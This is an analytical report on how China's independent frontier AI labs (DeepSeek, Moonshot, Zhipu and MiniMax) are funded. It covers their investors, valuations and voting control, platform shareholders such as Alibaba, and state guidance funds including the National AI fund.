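# Funding sources of Chinese frontier AI labs

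## The labs, their investors and how an investor can influence a lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Four of China's frontier labs are independent companies that do little besides build and sell models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai) and MiniMax. Their sales fall well short of what this work can cost. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on chips, rented servers and other AI infrastructure and took in about 475 million yuan from customers, according to *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026).

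The investors who fill this funding gap include large internet companies, central and local government funds, venture capital funds, a hedge fund founder and, since January 2026, anyone who buys shares on the Hong Kong exchange. The labs publish many of their models for anyone to download, so an investor's influence over a lab can affect which models the public gets and how much they are tested before release.

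### The four labs

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, and High-Flyer supplied most of its money for a long time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, and V4 followed in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek takes outside money for the first time*. The company closed its first round of outside investment in June 2026 and raised a second, much bigger round that October.

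Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. He took the company's Chinese name, "Dark Side of the Moon", from his favorite Pink Floyd album. These details come from *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot's models are called Kimi. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Its weights are open, so anyone can download those numbers and run or modify the model.

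Zhipu is the oldest of the four labs. Tsinghua researchers, including Tang Jie, founded it in 2019. It sells its GLM models mostly to businesses, increasingly for writing code. Yan Junjie, previously at the computer-vision firm SenseTime, started the Shanghai company MiniMax in late 2021. MiniMax makes the M series of language models, but it also invested early in video generation and companion chatbots. It earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to 虎嗅网's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026).

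Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao) and Tencent (Hunyuan) also train frontier models, but with in-house teams funded from the parent company's profits from shopping, advertising or games. An outsider who wants to influence the Qwen team has to go through Alibaba. Alibaba and Tencent also own stakes in the independent labs they compete with.

### What an investor buys

Most of the terms in these deals are easier to follow with numbers. An invented lab has 8 million shares, of which the founder owns 6 million and an early fund owns 2 million. A stake is the fraction of the company that someone owns, so the founder's stake is 75% and the fund's is 25%. A new investor and the founder agree that the lab is worth 800 million yuan before any new money comes in. This is the pre-money valuation, and it puts the price at 100 yuan a share. The investor pays 200 million yuan for 2 million newly issued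 shares. The lab is now worth 1 billion yuan, which is the post-money valuation, and the investor owns 20% of it.

The founder still has 6 million shares, but they now make up 60% of the company. The early fund's stake has fallen from 25% to 20%. This decrease is called dilution, and nobody has lost money through it. The founder's shares, for example, were worth 600 million yuan both before and after the deal.

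In a round as large as DeepSeek's, the pre-money and post-money valuations differ enough that it matters which one a headline uses. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* gives a pre-money figure equal to roughly 500 billion yuan. With the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek went on to raise, the post-money valuation should be about 606 billion. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* puts it at 615.5 billion, which is close enough to be the same deal, perhaps at a slightly later price.

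A founder's share of the votes can be larger than their share of the company. If each of the invented founder's shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one, the founder has 60 million of the 64 million votes, or 94%, while owning 60% of the company. A founder can also gain votes through a limited partnership, an investment vehicle in which one manager controls the decisions and the other investors only supply money. If each share carries one vote and the new investor's 200 million yuan goes in through a partnership that the founder manages, the founder votes 80% of the shares. DeepSeek used such partnerships for most of its outside investors in June. An investor with enough bargaining power can limit the founder's control by negotiating a contractual veto over listed decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares.

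Other terms govern when an investor can sell its shares or get its money back. A lock-up protects the company by stopping an investor from selling for a set period. A redemption right lets an investor make the company or the founder buy its shares back, often if the company has not listed on a stock market by a certain date. Suppose the new investor can demand its 200 million yuan back with 8% simple interest a year if the lab has not listed within five years. The total would then be 280 million yuan, and a founder with only 150 million in the bank would have a strong incentive to list the lab or find someone to buy the investor out.

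### Who owns and controls the labs

The table gives the position in December 2026, with the most recent valuation for each lab. The valuations are not fully comparable, because a private company's is the price in one negotiated deal, whereas a listed company's changes every trading day, and for these companies by a lot. Zhipu was worth $95 billion in mid-June according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, and $66 billion in early September according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The MiniMax figure is the oldest, from 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元*. Moonshot's comes from Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*.

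MiniMax trades as MINIMAX-W, according to 新浪财富汇's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水* (2026). In Hong Kong, a W in the stock name marks a company in which some shares carry more votes than others. Zhipu's stock name has no W. The "National AI fund" in the table is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which belongs to the central government. The STAR Market is the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

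| Lab | Main types of investor | Who controls the votes | Latest valuation | Valuation reported by | Listing status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder; internet and industrial companies; state-linked investors; venture funds | Liang Wenfeng, though the National AI fund has votes of its own | About 615 billion yuan ($92 billion), post-money, October 2026 | 钛媒体 | Private; preparing a STAR Market listing |
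| Moonshot | Internet companies; venture funds; state-owned China Mobile | Not public; investors have a say on a listing | About $50 billion, October 2026 | Kitson | Private; has filed confidentially in Hong Kong and plans to list in early 2027 |
| Zhipu | State-linked funds; venture funds; public shareholders | One vote per share | $66 billion, September 2026 | China Money Network | In Hong Kong since 8 January 2026; plans a second listing on the STAR Market |
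| MiniMax | Alibaba; the game company miHoYo; venture funds; public shareholders | Some shares carry extra votes | About HK$91 billion ($12 billion), July 2026 | 刘 | In Hong Kong since 9 January 2026; plans a second listing on the mainland |

### Four routes of influence

The most obvious way for a shareholder to make a lab hold back a model or spend more on testing is a vote or a veto. Moonshot's investors used a right of this kind in the summer of 2026, when the company sent them a shareholder resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing. This shows that they have a say over listings, but not whether they have one over models. Evidence of that could come from the company's articles, a shareholder agreement that lists investors' vetoes or, best of all, a case in which investors stopped something. The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that investors lack a veto, because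 a founder who expects a plan to be vetoed may never propose it.

Investors' deadlines for getting their money back influence a lab more indirectly. A venture fund has promised to repay its own backers within a fixed number of years, so it eventually has to sell, whether or not the timing suits the lab. The first lock-ups at Zhipu and MiniMax ended a day apart in Hong Kong in July 2026, providing a rough natural experiment. The released MiniMax shares belonged largely to early venture funds with exit targets, according to 虎嗅网, and the price fell by as much as 20% during the day. At Zhipu, the biggest holders of released shares were state-linked. *大模型“双雄”较巅峰期合计蒸发9000亿，解禁后迎来商业化大考* (吕 and 刘, 2026) reports that investors with nearly 70% of Zhipu's released shares promised to keep them, and the price rose 13%.

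Zhipu and MiniMax are not a clean comparison, because Zhipu released under 6% of its shares while MiniMax released a far larger portion and had just had a lukewarm reception for its M3 model. MiniMax's share price also fell even though Alibaba and miHoYo had promised to hold their shares. More importantly, a fall in the share price doesn't show that the lab changed what it does. Evidence of that would be a research project that the lab dropped, or a release that it hurried, as a redemption date in its prospectus approached, with documents or testimony connecting the decision to the date.

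An investor with no votes and no deadline may still influence a lab by controlling something it needs. 钛媒体 calls the industrial investors in DeepSeek's second round a map of AI infrastructure: the chipmakers CXMT and SMIC, the battery maker CATL, and Tencent and Meituan, which can supply computing and places to use the models. Computing is the scarcest of these. 钛媒体 also reports that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million to about 19 million yuan in China, more than five times the price in most countries. A lab that gets its servers from a shareholder has good reason to keep that shareholder happy, even one without votes.

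A list of a lab's investors doesn't show which of them also supply it with computing or bring it revenue. A company can also gain influence through such dealings without owning any of the lab. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi on their clouds, and China Money Network names none of the three among Moonshot's investors. Evidence that a shareholder has this influence would include the share of the lab's computing or revenue that comes from it, and whether the terms changed after a disagreement. Listed companies have to report large dealings of this sort.

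Government backing also gives some investors' wishes weight, and this remaining route is the hardest to pin down. The National AI fund put 1 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's first two rounds, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). In June, 1 billion yuan bought less than 0.3% of the company. The fund kept its voting rights, but they can hardly decide anything with so small a stake, so if Liang listens to the fund, it is presumably because the government is behind it.

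The Chinese government can direct a lab without owning shares in it. Moonshot had to unwind its overseas holding company before it could file for a listing, and The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* traces this to a move by Chinese regulators. A lab's compliance with official policy is therefore not enough to show that its shareholders influenced it. State shareholding probably adds to the government's influence if labs with a lot of state money follow official wishes sooner or further than labs with little, and probably doesn't if they all behave alike.

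### How good the sources are

Exchange filings are the strongest evidence, because companies face penalties for false statements in them. Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed, have had to publish prospectuses and results. DeepSeek has no such duty, but some of its investors are listed companies that must disclose information. In July 2026 Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, disclosed that a subsidiary had invested in DeepSeek through a fund. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) took the size of the round (about 50 billion yuan) and the post-money valuation (more than 350 billion yuan) from that filing.

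Anonymous sources had said a month earlier that the company was worth over $50 billion, as SiliconANGLE's *China's DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) relayed, and the filing supports them. One person told Jiang the figure was about 400 billion yuan, which looks high, although "more than 350 billion" does not strictly rule it out.

News reports can disagree even about listed companies. 李 (2026), in *千亿解禁压顶*, puts the portion of MiniMax that came out of lock-up in July at 34%, 虎嗅网 puts it at 45%, and 吕 and 刘 put it at about 60%. The percentages differ partly because the reports divide by different totals, but the share counts also differ, with figures of 107 million and 146 million.

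China's company registry is public and gives names, dates and amounts. 金融界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026) used it to show that Shixiang, one of DeepSeek's investors, set up a partnership in Tianjin with about 1.5 billion yuan of capital on 13 May 2026, during DeepSeek's first funding round. The registry does not include the private contracts that usually set out vetoes and redemption rights. It can also be hard to tell whose money is in an investment vehicle. Some firms with a place in DeepSeek's first round created further vehicles so that others could invest through them, and 黄 reports that Liang has begun vetting the final investors himself.

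Nearly everything else known about the private deals comes from anonymous sources. The fullest account of DeepSeek's second round is The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and Chinese outlets have repeated its numbers. According to 智东西, state-linked investors supplied 2% of the first round and 27% of the second, or 19% of the two together. The 19% is calculated correctly (29.5 billion yuan out of 155.5 billion), but the figures used could still be wrong. Copying has also introduced errors. 智东西 reports that technology companies supplied about 42% of both rounds combined, while 钛媒体 reports that they supplied 41.9% of the second round alone.

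Moonshot's $50 billion figure has the same weakness. Kitson and China Money Network were both repeating other reports, so their agreement does not count as two confirmations. DeepSeek's listing plan can be checked against a public record, because companies preparing to list on the mainland register with their local securities regulator. 东方财富网's *消息人士：DeepSeek已启动科创板上市筹备 正大量招人* (2026) reports that people familiar with the plan confirmed it, but that a search of the Zhejiang regulator's website had not turned up DeepSeek as of 10 September.

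## Alibaba, Tencent and other platform companies as shareholders

Platform companies are large internet companies that invest in AI labs and also sell cloud computing or run their own models. Alibaba and Tencent do all three. Both own shares in Moonshot and MiniMax, and Tencent has also invested in DeepSeek. Meituan, best known for food delivery, led one of Moonshot's funding rounds in 2026. The same company may own part of a lab, rent it servers and compete with it for customers.

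### Stakes in MiniMax and Zhipu

MiniMax is the easiest case to study because its large shareholdings are public. Just before the listing in January 2026, Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax, the game company miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. The article wrongly calls these investors controlling shareholders. The two founders, Yan Junjie and Yun Yeyi, owned about 31% of the company (excluding shares set aside for employees), and each of their shares carried ten votes.

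For every 100 shares in MiniMax, the founders therefore had about 307 votes and everyone else had 69. Alibaba held 13.66 of every 100 shares, which gave it 13.66 of those 376 votes, or 3.6%. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives nearly the same figure, 3.64%. On a few kinds of resolution, each share carries one vote, so Alibaba has 13.66% of the votes.

Alibaba bought more shares in MiniMax's IPO, and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund also invested, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). The IPO diluted existing shareholders. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) lists post-IPO stakes of 12.52% for Alibaba, 2.37% for Tencent and 4.24% for miHoYo.

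The percentages for Alibaba and Tencent look right. MiniMax sold HK$4.6 billion of new shares at HK$165 each, which is about 28 million shares, or 9% of the enlarged total. That would reduce Alibaba's stake from 13.66% to 12.4% and Tencent's from 2.6% to 2.4%. But miHoYo's stake would fall only to about 5.8%, so the 4.24% figure is either a mistake or leaves out some of its shares.

Alibaba had a paper profit on its MiniMax shares when the company listed, whichever funding round it bought them in. MiniMax had sold shares at prices from $1.69 in late 2021 to $15.14 in August 2025, and the listing price was about $21. At that price, the roughly 38 million shares Alibaba already held were worth about $810 million.

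When MiniMax applied to list, Alibaba also had a seat on its board, held by Chen Yingjie, a non-executive director and a managing director in Alibaba's strategic investment department. Directors see plans and accounts that ordinary shareholders don't, but Chen had only one vote. Chen isn't on the three-member corporate governance committee listed in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Alibaba's payments affiliate Ant are commonly named as early backers of Zhipu. The sizes of their stakes are unconfirmed, so Zhipu adds little to the evidence on platform companies as shareholders.

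### Moonshot's funding rounds

Moonshot was worth $4.3 billion at the end of December 2025, according to TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax went public the next month, but Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said he had no short-term plans to do so, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Instead, the company raised more money from private investors every couple of months.

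By mid-February Moonshot's valuation had passed $10 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026). That funding round is probably the one that China Daily (2026) says raised more than $700 million. In March Moonshot was discussing raising up to $1 billion more at a valuation of about $18 billion.

The next deal was twice that size. In May, Meituan's investment fund led a round of about $2 billion at a post-money valuation of just over $20 billion, according to Zhang's *Moonshot AI (月之暗面) Completes $2 Billion Funding Round*. The state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE also invested, and several existing shareholders bought more. 华尔街见闻's *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元* says the round closed only in late June. The dates needn't conflict, because investors often agree to a deal weeks before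 completing it.

By then, Moonshot was already trying to raise a further $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion, according to *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* (Jiang, 2026). Some of these details came from a WeChat post by HF Capital, the deal's financial adviser, which later removed them.

*China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July, the month it released Kimi K3. The valuation in the title is in Singapore dollars; in US dollars, it was $31.5 billion before the investment and $35 billion after. 李 (2026), in *Kimi完成F轮超35亿美元融资，投后估值涨至350亿美元*, reports that the round beat its target more than three times over, but this is true only of the bottom of the target range. The National AI fund was reportedly among the lead investors, according to KrASIA's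 *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO*.

It is less clear whether Moonshot's latest round has closed. Moonshot opened it at a pre-money valuation of $50 billion as soon as the July round closed. An investor told the Chinese press that it might close within a week, but it was still open on 5 August, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). Moonshot then told investors that the final closing would be on 27 August, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*, but China Money Network still described the round as ongoing on 3 September.

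In early October Kitson described the round as recent, and Al Bayan's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, gave the same $50 billion valuation. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile by a private research firm, says the round reportedly closed that month. It probably did, but the amount raised and the investors' names are not public. If the $50 billion is still the pre-money figure, Moonshot is now worth more than that.

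The last column of the table estimates how much of its stake an investor lost in each round if it bought no new shares. The estimate is the money raised divided by the post-money valuation. For the early 2026 round, this assumes that the $10 billion figure is post-money.

| Round | Money raised | Valuation | New or lead investors named | Reduction in an existing stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unconfirmed | $4.3 billion | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
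| Early 2026 | Over $700 million | Over $10 billion | Unconfirmed | About 7% |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | Over $20 billion, post-money | Meituan, China Mobile, CPE | About 10% |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion, post-money | National AI fund | 10% |
| Probably closed by October 2026 | Not public | About $50 billion, apparently pre-money | Not public | About 2% for each $1 billion raised |

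Sales explain part of the rise. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, roughly its current subscription and usage income projected over a year, reached $300 million in June, so the July investors paid almost 120 times revenue. Sacra puts the $50 billion valuation at about 50 times annualized revenue in August, which implies that revenue had reached around $1 billion and had grown faster than the valuation.

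### How much of Moonshot Alibaba owns

According to most accounts, Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot in early 2024 for about $800 million, paid partly in cloud computing. These figures are unconfirmed, and any error in them would carry over into the calculation that follows.

If all of Alibaba's shares were newly issued, $800 million for 36% valued Moonshot at about $2.2 billion after the deal. The three rounds between early 2026 and July then reduced each earlier investor's stake to 93%, 90% and 90% of its previous size, or about 75% overall, so Alibaba's 36% would have become about 27%. A 27% stake was worth about $9.5 billion at July's valuation, nearly twelve times what Alibaba is supposed to have paid.

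The true percentage could be lower, because the calculation leaves out any shares that Moonshot issued between early 2024 and the end of 2025. If those diluted Alibaba by another 15%, it would have had 23% in July, and the $50 billion round would have reduced that a little further. The percentage could also be higher, because Alibaba may have been one of the existing shareholders that bought more in May. A reasonable guess is between 20% and 30%.

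Alibaba may have lost a veto when its stake in Moonshot fell from 36% to 27%. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority of votes for major decisions such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. A shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block these decisions alone, while one with 27% needs other shareholders to vote with it. This assumes that Moonshot has one vote per share and that Alibaba has no contractual veto, but neither assumption has been confirmed.

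### Paying with computing

An investor that runs a cloud business can pay for shares with computing credit. The lab issues the shares right away and then spends the credit on the investor's servers.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of Alibaba's $800 million was credit and that each dollar of cloud service cost Alibaba 60 cents to provide. The $400 million of credit would then cost Alibaba $240 million, bringing the cost of the whole stake to $640 million. Alibaba's cloud business would also gain $400 million of demand, which would help it show growth.

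Alibaba's credit would be worth the full $400 million to Moonshot only if the company would have bought that much from Alibaba anyway. Moonshot couldn't use the credit to pay salaries or to buy from a cheaper provider. A valuation that counts a dollar of credit as a dollar of cash is therefore a bit too high.

Labs can also spend cash investments on services from the investor. CnTechPost reported that Moonshot planned to spend its early 2026 round mainly on computing power and on developing K3. The amount that went to Alibaba is not public. The amounts for MiniMax are public because Hong Kong's rules treat a shareholder with 10% or more as a connected party and require the company to disclose its larger dealings with that shareholder.

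MiniMax bought about $40,000 of cloud services from Alibaba in 2022, $3.1 million in 2023 and $10 million in 2024. In the first nine months of 2025 it bought $58.3 million, more than its total revenue of $53.4 million for the period. Alibaba paid MiniMax $233,009 to use its models, about 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on Alibaba's cloud in those nine months.

MiniMax set ceilings of $115 million, $125 million and $135 million on its Alibaba cloud purchases for 2026, 2027 and 2028. In August 2026 it moved to raise them to $300 million, $400 million and $500 million, TechNode reported. The new ceilings total $1.2 billion, more than half of the roughly $2.2 billion that MiniMax had raised from investors up to and including its listing, but MiniMax has not promised to spend that much.

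Other shareholders have some protection against a bad deal. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) called a shareholder meeting about the new ceilings, which a committee of independent directors and an outside financial adviser would assess. Under the original contract, Alibaba charges MiniMax according to its standard price list. MiniMax says that it compared several cloud providers before giving Alibaba more of its business, and that it negotiated the cloud contract separately from the one under which Alibaba uses MiniMax's models.

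None of these disclosed terms makes Alibaba the only supplier. But the terms deal with price, and a lab can pay a fair price and still depend on its supplier. If MiniMax plans a training run around Alibaba's servers, it can't quickly find that many elsewhere. This probably gives Alibaba more influence over MiniMax than its 3.6% of the votes does.

### Owning part of a competitor

A platform company can invest in labs that could take its customers as a form of insurance. If Alibaba's Qwen models fall behind and Moonshot's Kimi does well, Alibaba's shares in Moonshot gain value as Qwen loses it. By the estimate above, Alibaba's Moonshot stake was worth around $9.5 billion in July. Its MiniMax stake was worth about $1.5 billion after MiniMax's shares fell that month.

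Alibaba's stake in Moonshot only partly insures it against losing customers to Moonshot's Kimi. Suppose some customers switch from Qwen to Kimi, and 100 yuan of profit moves with them. Alibaba loses 100 yuan and gets back 27 through its shares, if it owns 27% of Moonshot. It gets a bit more if Moonshot serves those customers from Alibaba's cloud. If the customers go to ByteDance's Doubao instead, Alibaba gets nothing back. So Alibaba has good reason to help Moonshot compete with ByteDance, but it would still rather have the customers use Qwen.

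Access to technology seems a weaker reason to invest, at least for models with open weights. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Alibaba Cloud announced that it already had K3 running on a machine with 64 of Alibaba's own Zhenwu M890 chips and would sell access to the model, according to 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资*. Huawei had K3 working on its Ascend chips just as quickly, evidently without needing to own shares, since none of the reports on Moonshot's rounds name it as an investor.

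Alibaba may have gotten more help from the Kimi team than Huawei did. Alibaba's engineers worked with the team to tune the software, which cut the wait for the first word of an answer by about 35% and raised each chip's output by a factor of 1.8. 华尔街见闻 mentions no such joint work with Huawei. The work would help Alibaba even if Kimi took some customers from Qwen, because it shows buyers that Alibaba's chips can run a model of almost 3 trillion parameters. But a lab might give the same help to any large cloud provider that wanted to sell the lab's model.

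Shareholders can also learn things that competitors can't. Moonshot doesn't have to publish its revenue, but TechNode reported that Wang Xinyu, a partner at Meituan's fund, said it had passed $100 million a year in early March and $200 million a year in April. If Alibaba and Tencent get the same figures, they know how fast one of their competitors is growing, and perhaps which products are driving that growth. Shareholder agreements can restrict what investors see and whom they share it with, but Moonshot's are private, so it's unclear whether they do.

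Moonshot's server shortage in July 2026 is a rough test of how much a platform shareholder helps when a lab runs short of computing capacity. Alibaba runs one of China's largest clouds and is, by most accounts, a major shareholder in Moonshot. Even so, within 48 hours of K3's launch on 16 July, requests had nearly reached the capacity of Moonshot's servers. On 19 July the company stopped taking new consumer subscriptions so that it could keep serving people who had already paid.

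The episode may have an innocent explanation. Chips are scarce in China, so Alibaba may have had none to spare at short notice, or Moonshot may not have wanted to pay for more. But Alibaba also needed servers for its own models, and it launched Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, by 3 August. Showing that the conflict of interest did any harm would require evidence that Alibaba turned down a request from Moonshot or gave Qwen servers it had promised to Moonshot, and no such evidence has come out. The episode does suggest that Moonshot had no guaranteed claim on enough of Alibaba's computing capacity to meet a surge in demand.

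### Do rival shareholders cancel each other out?

Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, which compete with one another in several businesses. Each would probably resist anything that favored the others, and I think this leaves the founder free to do as he likes on some decisions but not on others.

Rival shareholders are most likely to check each other over exclusive deals. If Alibaba wanted Moonshot to train only on its servers, or to give it new models before anyone else, Tencent would have good reason to object. Whether its objection had any effect would depend on its rights as a shareholder. At MiniMax, for example, Alibaba owns about five times as much as Tencent, so Tencent's votes would carry little weight. Founders who hold most of the votes, as MiniMax's did at the listing, can refuse such a deal without Tencent's help.

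Balancing one platform shareholder with another works badly when both want the same thing. Alibaba and Tencent both have chatbots and sell computing to businesses, so they might both prefer that Moonshot sell its models through their clouds and leave consumers to them. A second platform company on the shareholder list would then add to the pressure on Moonshot to do so. Both would also want a high price when Moonshot lists.

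Rivalry among shareholders also does little to reduce a lab's dependence on a supplier. Tencent can in principle outvote Alibaba, but it would have to offer Moonshot some of its own servers to reduce that dependence. A lab is safer with several cloud providers, and it matters little whether they own shares in it. In the summer of 2026, money was easier for Moonshot to replace than computing. Investors offered it far more than it had asked for, but it still ran short of servers.

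How much influence the platform companies have at Moonshot is therefore still mostly guesswork. Moonshot has not disclosed any board seats, vetoes or exclusive supply terms held by these shareholders, and its application to list is confidential. The eventual prospectus should name the large shareholders and any directors they appointed. If Alibaba still owns at least 10%, the prospectus should also show how much Moonshot spends on Alibaba's cloud.

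## State funds and state-owned companies

Funds financed mainly by city and district governments supplied about 45% of the roughly 8.4 billion yuan Zhipu raised before it listed in January 2026. That is well above the 19% reported for state-linked investors in DeepSeek's two rounds. State-owned companies also invest in labs directly. China Mobile bought into Moonshot in May 2026, and China Mobile and China Telecom both own shares in DeepSeek.

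A lab that wants to avoid state money has few other sources of funding within China. Government funds supply more than 80% of the money in the country's primary market, where investors buy new shares in companies, according to Yue's *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (2025).

### How a guidance fund works

Chinese central and local governments set up guidance funds to draw other investors' money into industries the governments have chosen. For each fund, the government sets a fundraising target, puts in part of the money from its budget and looks for other investors to supply the rest. Most funds aim to get 70% to 80% from these other investors, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. To attract these investors, the government may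 give up some of its own returns or agree to bear their losses.

Chinese officials call the outside money "social capital", which sounds private but often isn't. It includes money from state-owned companies and state-run banks.

Most guidance funds are limited partnerships, so the manager makes the decisions. Luong and colleagues found that the manager can be a government body, a state-owned investment company or a hired professional firm. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a more state-dominated arrangement, in which a government agency manages the fund, keeps a veto and supplies most of the money. Zhipu's shareholders include both kinds of fund.

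State money often passes through several funds before it reaches a company. In January 2026, three Shanghai funds chose 17 smaller funds to invest in, six of them for AI. The city's funds are to supply 4.71 billion yuan, about a fifth of the combined 22.89 billion, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026).

Each extra layer of investment between a government and a company weakens the government's control over the company. If a city supplies 20% of a fund's money and the fund buys 5% of a lab, the city has paid for 1% of the lab, and the fund's manager casts the votes for the whole 5%.

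Local governments that invest in a fund usually want something for their city in return. A common condition is a local investment ratio. If the ratio is 1.5, a fund that takes 100 million yuan from a city has to bring 150 million yuan of investment there. A lab can help the fund meet this condition by opening and funding a subsidiary in the city.

Like a venture fund, a guidance fund eventually has to sell its shares. It can sell them on a stock exchange after the company lists, to another investor, or by exercising a redemption right if it has one.

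The officials and managers who chose an investment may have to answer for any loss of public money, even if the fund does well overall. Suppose a fund puts 100 million yuan into each of ten start-ups. Eight fail, one returns its 100 million and one returns 1.5 billion. The fund has turned 1 billion yuan into 1.6 billion, but an auditor who examines each investment separately will find eight failures. A manager who expects such an audit will prefer companies that already look safe.

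### What the 2025 rules changed

The General Office of the State Council (2025) published rules that January to deal with several of these problems. It told governments not to judge a fund only by the profit or loss of one project or one year, and encouraged them to excuse managers who did their work properly. It also required funds to write their exit conditions into their founding documents.

Governments may no longer set up funds to attract companies to their area. County governments need approval from a higher level of government to create a fund. But the rules only encourage governments to lower or drop local investment ratios, so a city can still require local investment in return for its money.

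The rules are meant to limit political interference in individual investments while keeping the funds as a whole under political control. Officials may monitor where a fund invests and appoint observers, but they may not use administrative powers to interfere in specific investment decisions. The same document requires Communist Party leadership throughout the management process. Fund managers will probably feel free to choose between two AI labs, but not to decide that AI is a bad investment.

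In January 2026, the central planning agency and three other government departments added 14 measures on where government investment funds should invest and who should manage them. One aim was to stop regions from all backing the same industries, according to *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026). The planning agency also issued rules for evaluating the funds (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the measures or rules have changed how funds treat AI labs. Zhipu's state investors had already bought their shares by January 2026.

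### The National AI fund

The National AI fund is much larger than any of the local funds that invested in Zhipu. It was approved on 17 January 2025 and has 60.06 billion yuan of registered capital, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. An industry ministry official said in The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) that China's industry and finance ministries guided its creation. Zhang (2025) reported that the fund is based in Shanghai, has a 13-year life and is managed by Guozhi Investment.

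Its only limited partner is the third phase of the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the chip fund called the Big Fund, which supplied 60 billion yuan. The third phase has 344 billion yuan, and the Ministry of Finance is its largest shareholder, according to Fortune (2024). TrendForce counts 19 shareholders, including several of China's largest state-owned banks.

Press reports sometimes name the Big Fund as an investor in a lab when they mean the National AI fund. The mistake is understandable because the Big Fund supplied 99.9% of the AI fund's money, but the AI fund has its own manager and purpose, and is less than a fifth the size of the 344-billion-yuan Big Fund. These reports wrongly suggest that the Big Fund, a chip investor, has moved into AI models.

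The AI fund's stated aim is to "invest early, invest small, and invest in cutting-edge areas", including computing power, algorithms, data and applications. But it has made large, late investments in frontier labs, backing DeepSeek, and reportedly Moonshot, when each was already worth more than $30 billion. The 2 billion yuan it has put into DeepSeek is only about 3% of its money, so it could still invest most of the rest in young companies.

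### Zhipu's state-linked shareholders

Zhipu's prospectus, published in December 2025, shows where every large shareholder's money comes from. The table lists the funds that owned at least 1% of Zhipu before the listing and get most of their money from a local government or the companies it controls.

| Government behind the fund | Fund | Invested (million yuan) | Stake before listing | Stake after listing |
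|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | Haihe Fuxin Youda | 950 | 3.90% | 3.57% |
| Haidian district, Beijing | Zhongguancun Science City | 500 | 2.05% | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai | Zhuhai Huafa | 500 | 2.05% | 1.88% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | Zhihui Linghang | 500 | 2.05% | 1.88% |
| Beijing | Beijing AI industry fund | 400 | 1.98% | 1.81% |
| Hangzhou | Hangzhou Chengtou | 350 | 1.44% | 1.31% |
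| Daxing district, Beijing | Daxing Industrial Fund | 300 | 1.23% | 1.13% |
| Chengdu High-tech Zone | High-tech Orinno | 300 | 1.23% | 1.13% |
| Total | | 3,800 | 15.9% | 14.6% |

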